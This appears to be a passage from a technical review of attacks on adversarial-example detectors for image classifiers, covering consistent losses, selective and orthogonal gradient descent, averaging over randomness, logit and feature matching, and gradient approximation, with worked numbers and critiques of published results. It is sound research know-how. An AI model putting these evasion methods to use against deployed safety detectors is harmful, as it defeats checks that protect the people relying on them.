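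The detectors can be used in two ways. In what Yin and colleagues call integrated classification, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a logit below a threshold. Generative classification uses no separate classifier. The system chooses the class whose detector gives the highest logit and rejects the image if that logit is below the threshold.

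To attack the integrated version, Yin and colleagues first tried the joined function $G$ from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, but the search got stuck. The classifier's highest wrong logit switched repeatedly between positive and negative, while the detectors kept rejecting the image by a wide margin. This looks like the weakness of $G$ when the top logit isn't safely positive. Suppose the classifier already gives a wrong label with a logit of 5, and the detectors reject the image with a score of 20. The extra output is 5 × (1 + 20) = 105, so the loss is 105 − 5 = 100. Lowering the detectors' score by one reduces the loss by 5, but lowering the top logit by one reduces it by 20. The search can therefore bring the loss to zero by shrinking the top logit to zero, while the detectors still reject the image.

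They replaced $G$ with a simpler loss that handles one goal at a time. With $Z$ for the classifier's logits, $h_i$ for the logit of class $i$'s detector and $y$ for the true label, the attack minimises

$$\ell(x') = \begin{cases} Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i & \text{if the classifier still outputs } y,\\[4pt] -\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

While the label is correct, the search reduces the true class's lead. Once the label is wrong, the search raises the highest detector logit among the wrong classes.

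Yin and colleagues seemed to have done everything right, so Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence, one of the thirteen they studied, to resist their attacks. They then found a problem in the part of the loss that deals with the detectors. To get an image accepted, the attacker has to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier gives, but this loss may work on a different detector.

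Suppose the classifier labels an altered cat as a dog. The dog detector gives a logit of −6, the ship detector gives −1 and the threshold is 0. The ship detector's logit is the highest among the wrong classes, so the loss is 1. If the search raises that logit to 3, the loss falls to −3. But the label is still "dog" and the dog detector still gives −6, so the system still rejects the image. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the system may reject even an image with the lowest possible loss.

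For the generative version, Yin and colleagues used only the detector part, $-\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$, as the loss. Suppose the cat, dog and ship detectors give a cat image logits of 4, 1 and 0. If the search raises all three by 5, they become 9, 6 and 5. The loss improves from −1 to −6, but the label is still "cat". Yin and colleagues had compared this loss on CIFAR-10 with the usual training loss and the Carlini-Wagner loss, both computed from the detectors' logits, and it was the strongest of the three. But comparing the losses with each other could not show whether all three had flaws. The Carlini-Wagner loss, for instance, measures whether a wrong detector has the highest logit, but not whether that logit clears the threshold.

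Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. An inconsistent loss can lead to the wrong image even when its gradient is easy to follow, unlike the gradients of the softmax losses. The researchers list consistency as an issue for five of the thirteen defences.

### One attack for each target class

Raising the logit of whichever detector matches the current label, a fix that Tramèr and colleagues considered, still wastes steps if the label changes during the search. An attack might raise the dog detector's logit for 50 steps, then have to start on the ship detector because the classifier's label has changed to "ship".

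They therefore chose the target class $t$ in advance and used it in both parts of the loss:

$$m_t(x') = \max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \qquad \ell_t(x') = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') > -\kappa,\\[4pt] -h_t(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(They write their losses with the opposite sign and maximise them.) If the target is "dog", the search first raises the dog logit until it leads the others by $\kappa$, and then raises only the dog detector's logit, so the ship detector no longer matters.

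The small margin $\kappa$ keeps the label from flipping back as soon as the search starts to optimise against the detector. A larger margin would add distortion without helping the attack, because this defence never checks the classifier's confidence.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run this targeted attack once for each wrong class and keep the best result. This turned out to be easier to write correctly than a single untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10 it takes nine runs, and Tramèr and colleagues used 100 PGD steps for each.

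For the generative version they replaced the classifier's logits in $m_t$ with those of the detectors:

$$m_t(x') = \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x') - h_t(x').$$

With this loss, the search can succeed by lowering the logit of the true class's detector as well as by raising that of the target class's detector. The original loss and the attack used in training both left out the true class's detector. The cat detector, for example, was trained to give low logits to altered dogs and ships, but was never trained on altered cats. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training every detector on altered versions of every image might make the defence more robust.

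The evaluation measured robust accuracy, which here means the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or labels correctly. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the false positive rate was 5%.

| Version | Robust accuracy with the original loss | Robust accuracy with one targeted attack per class |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

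The new attack also uses more computation, since it makes nine searches for each image, but that alone probably doesn't explain the drop. When Yin and colleagues attacked single detectors with 500 steps instead of 20, the detectors performed almost exactly as before. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps in their own attack and restarted it from ten random points, accuracy fell by only about one more percentage point.

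That is also part of their argument that the remaining 11% and 37% are close to the true figures. They add that the detectors are simple, and that images altered to raise a detector's logit without limit come to look like that detector's class, as happens with other networks that resist attack. The integrated version is therefore weak, while the generative version offers some protection. But its 37% is less than the about 46% that the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept at the same distortion limit without a detector.

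### The weighted sum and perturbation waste

A loss can reflect both goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and still work poorly for optimising them together. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) starts from ordinary PGD, which minimises a classifier loss $L$ that is low when the image gets the target label. PGD's only constraint is the distortion limit, which it enforces by clipping.

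A detector adds another constraint. If $g$ is the detector's score, with positive values meaning rejection, the attacker now has to solve

$$\text{minimise}\quad L(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; g(x')\le 0.$$

No simple clipping operation moves an image to the nearest one that the detector accepts. Swapping the roles of $L$ and $g$ doesn't help either, since getting the target label would then become the difficult constraint. The usual way out is a Lagrangian relaxation, which drops the detector constraint and adds its score to the loss with a weight:

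$$\text{minimise}\quad L(x') + \lambda\, g(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the classifier loss. With $\lambda = 2$, lowering the score by 1 counts as much as lowering the loss by 2. This method has guarantees for convex functions, which have no separate valleys for a search to get stuck in, but neural networks are not convex. The attacker has to find a good $\lambda$ by trial and error, as with the constant $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and one value may not suit the whole search.

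Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical failure perturbation waste, in which an image meets one goal by more than it needs to while missing the other. Suppose the detector's score is −6, so it accepts the image easily, but the classifier still gives the true label and its loss is 1. A step that takes the score to −9 and the classifier loss to 2 improves the weighted sum at $\lambda = 1$ from −5 to −7. A weighted sum can therefore be inconsistent too, since this one improved even though the detector was already accepting the image and the label became harder to change.

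Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density estimation had partly avoided this problem by setting the detector penalty to zero once the density was high enough, a cut-off that a plain weighted sum lacks.

### When the two gradients conflict

Whether a weighted step helps depends on the angle between the gradients of the classifier loss and the detector's score. In a two-pixel image, for example, these gradients might be $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.8, so moving straight downhill on one raises the other.

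A weighted step moves against

$$(1, 0) + \lambda\,(-0.8,\, 0.6) = (1-0.8\lambda,\; 0.6\lambda).$$

For a small step of size $\alpha$, the change in each quantity is $-\alpha$ times the dot product of its own gradient with this vector. That gives

$$\Delta L \approx -\alpha\,(1-0.8\lambda), \qquad \Delta g \approx -\alpha\,(\lambda-0.8).$$

A step lowers the classifier loss only if $\lambda$ is below 1.25, and it lowers the detector's score only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. It therefore lowers both only if $\lambda$ is between 0.8 and 1.25.

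| $\lambda$ | Change in classifier loss, divided by $\alpha$ | Change in detector score, divided by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |

The useful range of $\lambda$ also moves when either gradient changes length. If the detector's gradient shrinks by half during the search, to $(-0.4, 0.3)$, the range becomes 1.6 to 2.5. This does not overlap the earlier range, so no fixed $\lambda$ would help both goals at both points. Logits keep the slopes on a similar scale, which makes large swings less likely, but they may not prevent a change as small as a factor of two.

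Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this angle on a real detector. Part of their detector reconstructs a CIFAR-10 classifier's earlier layers from its last one and treats large errors as a sign of an attack. They took 1,000 successful PGD examples and compared the gradient that would keep the label wrong with the gradient that would lower this reconstruction score. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The median cosine was −0.762, close to the −0.8 in the example, and 99.8% of the images had a negative cosine. At the median angle, the largest useful $\lambda$ is only about 1.7 times the smallest.

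Some designers rely on conflicting gradients to protect a detector. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) proposes a detector that compares an image's label and internal representation with those of altered copies. The paper argues that an attacker has to make large changes to pass the label check and small changes to pass the representation check, so the gradients cancel. Its measurements are less convincing. At one step size, the share of gradients in conflict fell from about 56% to 49% as the distortion limit grew. If this is the share of pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs, as the paper's illustration suggests, about 50% would be expected even from unrelated gradients.

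### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that do without $\lambda$. The simpler one, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time:

1. Check the classifier's label for the current image.
2. If it is not the target, take a step that lowers the classifier loss $L$. If it is the target, take a step that lowers the detector's score $g$.
3. Bring the image back within the distortion limit, and repeat.

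At each step, the attack lowers the classifier loss if the classifier doesn't yet give the label the attacker wants, and otherwise works on the detector. Because each step uses only one gradient, it doesn't matter if one is much longer than the other. The targeted loss that Tramèr and colleagues used has the same structure, plus the margin $\kappa$. *GeoDetect* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that handle both images and text, still uses selective descent as one of two attacks that take the detector into account.

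Alternating between the classifier's gradient and the detector's works poorly when the two conflict. In the two-pixel example, a step of length 1 against the classifier's gradient lowers the classifier loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 0.8. If the label then changes to the target, a step of the same length against the detector's gradient lowers the score by 1 but raises the classifier loss by 0.8. After both steps, the loss and the score are each only 0.2 lower than at the start, and the label may well have changed back.

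Orthogonal gradient descent keeps the same switching rule but changes the direction of the steps. From the gradient it is about to follow, it removes the part that lies along the other gradient. The direction $d$ is

$$d = \begin{cases}\nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if the label is not } t,\\[10pt] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if the label is } t,\end{cases}$$

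and the attack updates the image with $x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(x_i - \alpha d)$. For the example, the direction for the classifier is

$$(1,0) - (-0.8)\,(-0.8,\,0.6) = (1,0)-(0.64,\,-0.48) = (0.36,\,0.48).$$

Its dot product with the detector's gradient is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0. Moving against it therefore lowers the classifier loss and leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. Any remaining change comes from curvature and becomes negligible for small enough steps. The matching direction for the detector is $(0, 0.6)$, which leaves the classifier loss unchanged to first order.

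Both directions have length 0.6. If the attacker rescales them to length 1 and takes one step along each, the classifier loss and the detector's score both fall by 0.6, three times as much as with the two selective steps. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing, and no small step can lower both quantities.

The update rule printed in the paper is different. For the case where the label is still wrong, it reads

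$$\nabla L - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L}\nabla g,$$

which, in the usual notation, subtracts the part of the detector's gradient that lies along the classifier's gradient. In the example that part is $(-0.8, 0)$, so the result is $(1.8, 0)$. This is just the classifier's gradient made longer, and a step against it would raise the detector's score by 1.44 times the step size. Bryniarski and colleagues state that the direction should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so the intended expression is $\nabla L - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla g}\nabla L$, as in the formula for $d$ above. The case where the label is already the target has the same slip.

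If this is added to ordinary PGD, the sign step can make the update no longer orthogonal. PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit normally keeps only the sign of each component, which would turn $(0.36, 0.48)$ into $(1, 1)$. Moving against $(1, 1)$ raises the detector's score by 0.2 times the step size. Bryniarski and colleagues use the gradient itself in their update, not its signs.

### Results on three detectors

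Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on three CIFAR-10 detectors. (They also attacked a fourth, based on steganalysis, whose gradient they had to approximate.)

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed Honeypot, which sets a trap by training the classifier to respond to certain small patterns. This gives a gradient attack an easy way to change the label. Images altered this way produce inner activations like those the planted patterns produce, and the detector rejects images whose activations match too closely. Honeypot works well against attackers who don't know about it. A one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the altered images from natural ones almost perfectly.

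Dense Layer Analysis, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the activations in the classifier's dense layers, in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer.

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, by Tian and colleagues, runs the image through the classifier and through a similar network with an extra transformation at the front, then compares the two outputs. Tian and colleagues expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, where a slight shift of the boundary changes the label.

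Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class and counted as a success only if the classifier assigned that class and the detector accepted the image. The distortion limits were 0.01 and 0.031 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.5 and 8 steps out of 255.

| Detector | Attack | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
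|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |

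For comparison, they report that the success rates in the original evaluations, at the smaller limit, were 2% for Honeypot, at most 13% for Dense Layer Analysis and at most 9% for the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector. They used the designers' trained models, although they had to convert Honeypot to different software. The designers of Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the attack images also evaded their detectors.

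The abstract reports 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate, and Bryniarski and colleagues kept that wording, without conditions, in the 2022 conference version. For these three detectors, the result holds at the larger distortion limit and a 5% false positive rate. At the smaller limit, only the orthogonal attack on Honeypot reached 100% success. The discussion of Honeypot also reports a success rate above 99.9% "even at a 50% false positive rate", but the measured rates at that setting are 93% and 92%. The practical conclusion still holds, since hardly anyone would run a detector that rejects half of all natural images. However, at the smaller limit, Dense Layer Analysis stopped one attack in six even at a 5% false positive rate.

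The detectors they describe as previously unbroken include Honeypot, whose basic version had already been broken. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) cut that version's detection rate to 0% without exceeding the original distortion limits. Shan and colleagues then added randomness and extra layers to counter the attack.

The orthogonal attack was not always more successful. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often at the smaller limit, and it also did better at the larger limit with 50% false positives. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that the two gradients sometimes point in similar directions. If the detector's gradient in the two-pixel example were $(0.8, 0.6)$, a selective step of length 1 for the classifier would lower the classifier loss by 1 and the detector's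 score by 0.8. The orthogonal attack would remove the component along the detector's gradient and leave the detector's score unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured the angle between the gradients for this detector, so this explanation is only a guess. An attacker could easily try removing that component only when the gradients point in opposing directions.

The difference has distorted later comparisons. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* and Yun and colleagues both report 62.6% robust accuracy for Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit and a 5% false positive rate. That figure is 100% minus the orthogonal attack's 37.4%. The selective attack's result would give 17%.

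A plain weighted sum can be a stronger attack than the orthogonal method. Yun and colleagues tried both on their own detector at the larger limit. At a 5% false positive rate, the system had 33.7% robust accuracy under the orthogonal attack, but only 20.7%, 22.6% and 23.4% under weighted sums with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The difference may not be due to the update rule alone, because the weighted attack accepted any wrong label, whereas Bryniarski and colleagues had aimed their orthogonal attack at a particular one.

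The three weights span a factor of four, which is wider than the range that would help both goals at the median angle Yun and colleagues measured, yet the results differ by less than three percentage points. That angle is for the reconstruction part of their detector, while the attack targets the whole score. Still, the small difference suggests that an attack can work despite conflicting gradients, even when many of its steps help only one goal. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to new detectors. Running all three attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds gives a safer estimate than relying on one.

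## What if the detector is random or has no usable gradient?

The attacks described so far follow a gradient through the detector. A detector that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time it runs, and one that rounds or counts has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Attackers have overcome both problems by averaging over the random choices, replacing the rounding or counting step with a smooth one, and optimizing for something other than the detector's score.

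### Averaging over dropout

The dropout test by Feinman and colleagues measures how much the classifier's outputs disagree as dropout switches off random parts of the network. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$, and $L$ is the number of runs, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The uncertainty $U(x)$ is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. Two runs that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have an uncertainty of 0.005, while two that give (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an uncertainty of 0.5. The detector rejects an image if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

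Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of examples from two older attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of examples from their own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. No other detector in their study did as well on CIFAR-10.

The original paper's results already showed a weakness in the uncertainty test, though. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised the uncertainty of 83% of images. When the same attack continued well past that point, it raised the uncertainty of only 4%. Once an image is deep inside the wrong class, the network's randomized runs agree on the wrong label. Feinman and colleagues relied on their density test to catch such images, and combined the two scores in one detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked the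 two tests separately.

They first tried the joined function $G$ that had worked on trained detectors, with $U(x)-\tau$ in place of the detector's logit. The extra output was therefore

$$\big(1+U(x)-\tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i .$$

The detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the probabilities inside $U$, which cause the same trouble with the constant $c$ as in other losses. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit for "cat" is 10 higher than the logit for "dog" in half the runs and 10 lower in the other half. The uncertainty is about 0.5, which is 25 times the threshold. Yet if the gap shrinks from 10 to 9 in all the runs where "cat" is higher, $U$ changes by less than 0.0001.

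Their second attack leaves $U$ out altogether. It draws $K$ random dropout patterns, freezes each one to get $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and adds up the usual loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With "dog" as the target, every frozen network that favours "cat" by 10 now adds 10 to the loss, and moving its logits one unit towards "dog" reduces the loss by 1. If the image fools enough frozen networks, it will probably also fool the new ones the detector draws.

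Uncertainty can be high even when every run gives the same label. For example, if there are two classes and two runs give the target class probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, both runs pick the target class, but their uncertainty is 0.08, four times the threshold. A confidence margin $\kappa$ above zero helps because it pushes the target class's probability towards 1 in every run.

The summed loss succeeded on 98% of images. The mean $L_2$ distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice something odd. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as five times the baseline. It is 6.5 times the 0.169 they give for their main undefended network, so they may have used a different network here. Spread evenly over the image, this distortion changes each colour value by about five steps out of 255, and Carlini and Wagner still could not see the difference.

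They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Building an image that fools networks the attacker has not seen is harder than building one that fools a single known network. Because the detector is random, even an attacker with perfect knowledge of it has to solve something close to this transfer problem.

The same approach works for other random defences under the name expectation over transformation. If $r$ stands for the random choices, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

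$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[\ell_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x \ell_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x \ell_{r_i}(x).$$

This takes more computation, since each step needs $n$ gradients instead of one. The attacker also has to average the right loss, which caused problems with the next detector.

### A test that punishes both timid and confident attacks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the image instead of switching off parts of the network. They had noticed that an adversarial image tends to be surrounded by its true class. Noise seldom restores the right label, but it shifts the logits in that direction. For a predicted label $y$ and every other class $i$, the detector measures how far $i$ catches up with $y$ on average when the noise $\delta$ is added:

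$$\bar\Delta_{i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big) - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big)\Big].$$

It rescales this number using the usual mean and spread for that pair of classes, and rejects the image if any class catches up too much. It also takes the class that catches up most as a guess at the true label.

Against ordinary PGD, the test caught 99.1% of adversarial images on a large CIFAR-10 network, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues then attacked their own test using PGD, with the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. They took this method from the attack on dropout and found that it worked better than sending gradients through the test. The test still caught 71.4% of adversarial images, with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

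Tramèr and colleagues found the reason by splitting the statistic in two:

$$\bar\Delta_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of its average lead with noise. Their sum is how much noise reduces the lead on average. The numbers below are invented and ignore the rescaling, but they illustrate how the standard attacks fail if the threshold is 2.

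| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the boundary, so $s_2$ is tiny but noise easily pushes the image back. PGD keeps increasing the lead for as long as it runs, which makes $s_2$ abnormally large. Averaging over noise improves $s_1$, but the loss still rewards a bigger lead. This detector can reject an image for high confidence, which was harmless against the dropout test because it makes the runs agree.

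### Matching a natural image

An attacker therefore needs an image whose lead is ordinary both with and without noise. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

If a natural image of a dog has logits of 2 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the attack alters the cat image until its logits are close to (2, 8, 1). Logits of (2, 40, 1) would also give the label "dog", but this loss would be large because 40 is far from 8.

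Matching always fooled the classifier with pixel changes of at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Roth and colleagues also proposed a version of the detector that combines ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image, but it caught only 10%. Each added kind of noise gives the detector another chance to reject a natural image, so the defender has to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

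The matching loss contains no noise, so it does not control $s_1$. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over noisy copies of $x'$, so that the noisy logits also stayed close to those of the natural image. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects natural images. Roth and colleagues had applied the same averaging to a loss that rewards confidence, and the detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial examples.

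Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently arrived at almost the same attack. Instead of copying one natural image, they computed the average logits of all natural images that the classifier assigns to the target class, once without noise ($h_t$) and once with it ($h'_t$). Their loss is

$$\alpha\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|Z(x'+\delta)-h'_t\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.25 .$$

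They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes the clean logits and the average noisy logits as input and can learn any pattern in them. The table shows the share of adversarial images each detector caught on a CIFAR-10 classifier at one of the four noise levels they tried.

| Attack | Original test, 1% false positives | Original test, 5% false positives | Trained detector, 1% false positives | Trained detector, 5% false positives |
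|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Same loss, with noisy copies | 3.6% | 48.8% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Logit matching | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Noisy copies alone can sometimes get past the original test, as the 3.6% shows, but at the two higher noise levels the test still caught 58.4% and 77.6% of those images at the same false positive rate. Matching reduced the detection rate to 2.2% or less at every noise level, even at a 5% false positive rate.

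Hosseini and colleagues next trained the neural detector on matched images, and it caught 62.7% of new ones at a 5% false positive rate. An attacker who added this detector's own loss to the matching loss reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, it caught 83.1% of plain matched images but only 2.9% of those built against it. They conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, since it tested one classifier and a detector with two hidden layers of 100 units. The experiment does show that retraining helped this detector recognise past attacks but did very little to help it detect the next one.

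### Matching features instead of logits

An attacker can copy more than logits. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) proposed a classifier that scores how well each possible label accounts for the image. For each class, one network produces a range of short hidden descriptions of the image, and the system draws ten at random. Two more networks turn each description back into an image and a label. The class's logit combines four scores, including how well the rebuilt image and label match the originals. A separate check then rejects the input if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images with the predicted label.

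An attack on all of this at once would have to go through three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the score for the rebuilt label varied much between classes, so they ran PGD on that score alone. This cut the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. To cope with the random sampling, they drew 100 descriptions per class during the attack instead of ten. Although the attack ignored the detector, the detector caught only 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

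Minimising the detector's own score turned out to be slow and unsuccessful. Matching the rebuilt label's logits to those of a natural image from another class worked on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Then they noticed an easier target. The CIFAR-10 version doesn't read pixels. It reads features $\Phi(x)$ from a middle layer of an ordinary, already trained network, so the attack only has to minimise

$$\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

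This attack succeeded every time. If $\Phi(x')$ equalled $\Phi(x_t)$ exactly, the random sampling, the detector and everything else computed from the features would behave as they do for the natural image. In practice a close match is enough. The attacker needs no weight to balance the classifier against the detector, and no gradient from either.

On MNIST the attacks worked with a probability of about 90% for each image. This was partly because the classifier's random sampling made it mislabel unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image until the classifier mislabeled it. Fixing the random draws did not affect accuracy, and a PGD attack that then stopped as soon as an image fooled both the classifier and the detector succeeded on every image.

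Matching protects the attacker only against tests that use the matched layer or something computed from it. A detector that uses the pixels directly can still distinguish an altered image of a cat from a real image of a dog.

### Smoothing a count

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector that examines the pixels. Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in images, and the paper treats an adversarial change as a kind of accidental hidden message. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related, and small changes disturb that relation.

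The simpler of their two feature sets, called SPAM, takes the difference between each pixel and its neighbour and asks how likely each difference is to follow another. For the rightward direction, with $A$ for the table of differences, it estimates

$$M_{a,b} = \Pr\big(A_{i,j+1}=a \;\big|\; A_{i,j}=b\big).$$

It uses only whole-number differences from −3 to 3, so $M$ has 49 entries. The detector computes such a table in each of eight directions, averages the four straight tables and the four diagonal tables separately, and passes the resulting 98 numbers to a classifier.

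The entries of $M$ come from counts, which have no useful gradient. If a difference of 2.3 rounds down to 2, changing it to 2.4 doesn't change any count. The final classifier also wasn't a neural network. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that existing attacks could not be run directly on their detector, and they left open how to attack it.

Attackers commonly get past such a step with the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. They run the real detector to get its output, but compute the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth one. To attack through rounding, for example, they can treat the output as equal to the input, which gives a slope of 1 instead of 0. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used BPDA against feature squeezing, a detector that smooths an image or reduces its number of colour levels and rejects it if the classifier's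 probabilities change too much. At a 10% false positive rate on ImageNet, feature squeezing caught 73.7% of attacks made without knowledge of it, but at most 0.2% of those that used BPDA. However, the attacker could change each pixel by a tenth of its full range, which often leaves visible marks.

Bryniarski and colleagues built a smooth version of the count for SPAM. The ordinary count adds 1 for every pair whose second difference rounds down to $a$, while theirs adds the unrounded difference divided by $a$. With $a=2$, a difference of 2.3 adds 1.15 and a difference of 2.4 adds 1.2, so the search has a slope to follow. The printed formula divides by zero when $a$ is 0, one of the seven values SPAM uses, so their code presumably treats that case differently. The slope is also crude, because moving a difference from 2.3 to 2.9 increases the smooth count but doesn't change the true count. An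 attack can still work if the steps help often enough.

With this gradient they ran orthogonal gradient descent on ImageNet. At a distortion limit of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, 98.8% of the attacks reached their target class undetected, compared with less than 3% for the best attack in the original paper. At a limit of 0.031, 100% did.

At a 50% false positive rate, the success rates were only 54% at the smaller limit and 62% at the larger one. Bryniarski and colleagues had difficulty getting this detector to score an altered image as more natural than the original. A detector that rejects half of all natural images should then reject about half of the altered ones too, which is roughly what happened at the smaller limit.

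Unlike the attacks on Honeypot and the other two detectors, this one did not use the designers' trained model. Liu and colleagues wrote their code in MATLAB and used an ensemble of simple linear classifiers for the final decision. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector and trained a three-layer neural network on the SPAM features instead. In one passage they treat this network as the detector, and in another they describe using its gradients to attack the original one, so it is unclear how closely the 98.8% reflects the system Liu and colleagues built. The result is good evidence against the claim that SPAM features reveal adversarial images, which is what Bryniarski and colleagues set out to test. They did not attack the second, richer feature set, because they expected it to add little.

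### A detector that counts attack steps

A smooth approximation works only if the operation it replaces is nearly smooth. The detector that Yu and colleagues proposed in the same paper counts how many steps an attack takes, and that count is much less smooth than rounding.

Their detector applies two tests to an image. Random noise must not change the classifier's probabilities much, and a gradient attack must be able to change the label within a few steps. Natural images usually pass both, because nearby regions with wrong labels are easy to find by following the gradient but too sparse for random noise to hit. An adversarial image just across the boundary fails the noise test. Moving it deeper into the wrong class lets it pass that test, but the detector's gradient attack then needs more steps to change its label.

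Roth and colleagues provide some independent support for the step test. On CIFAR-10, they measured an average $L_2$ distance to the nearest boundary of 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. The difference is in the direction the test relies on, but they considered it too small to explain why adversarial images are detectable.

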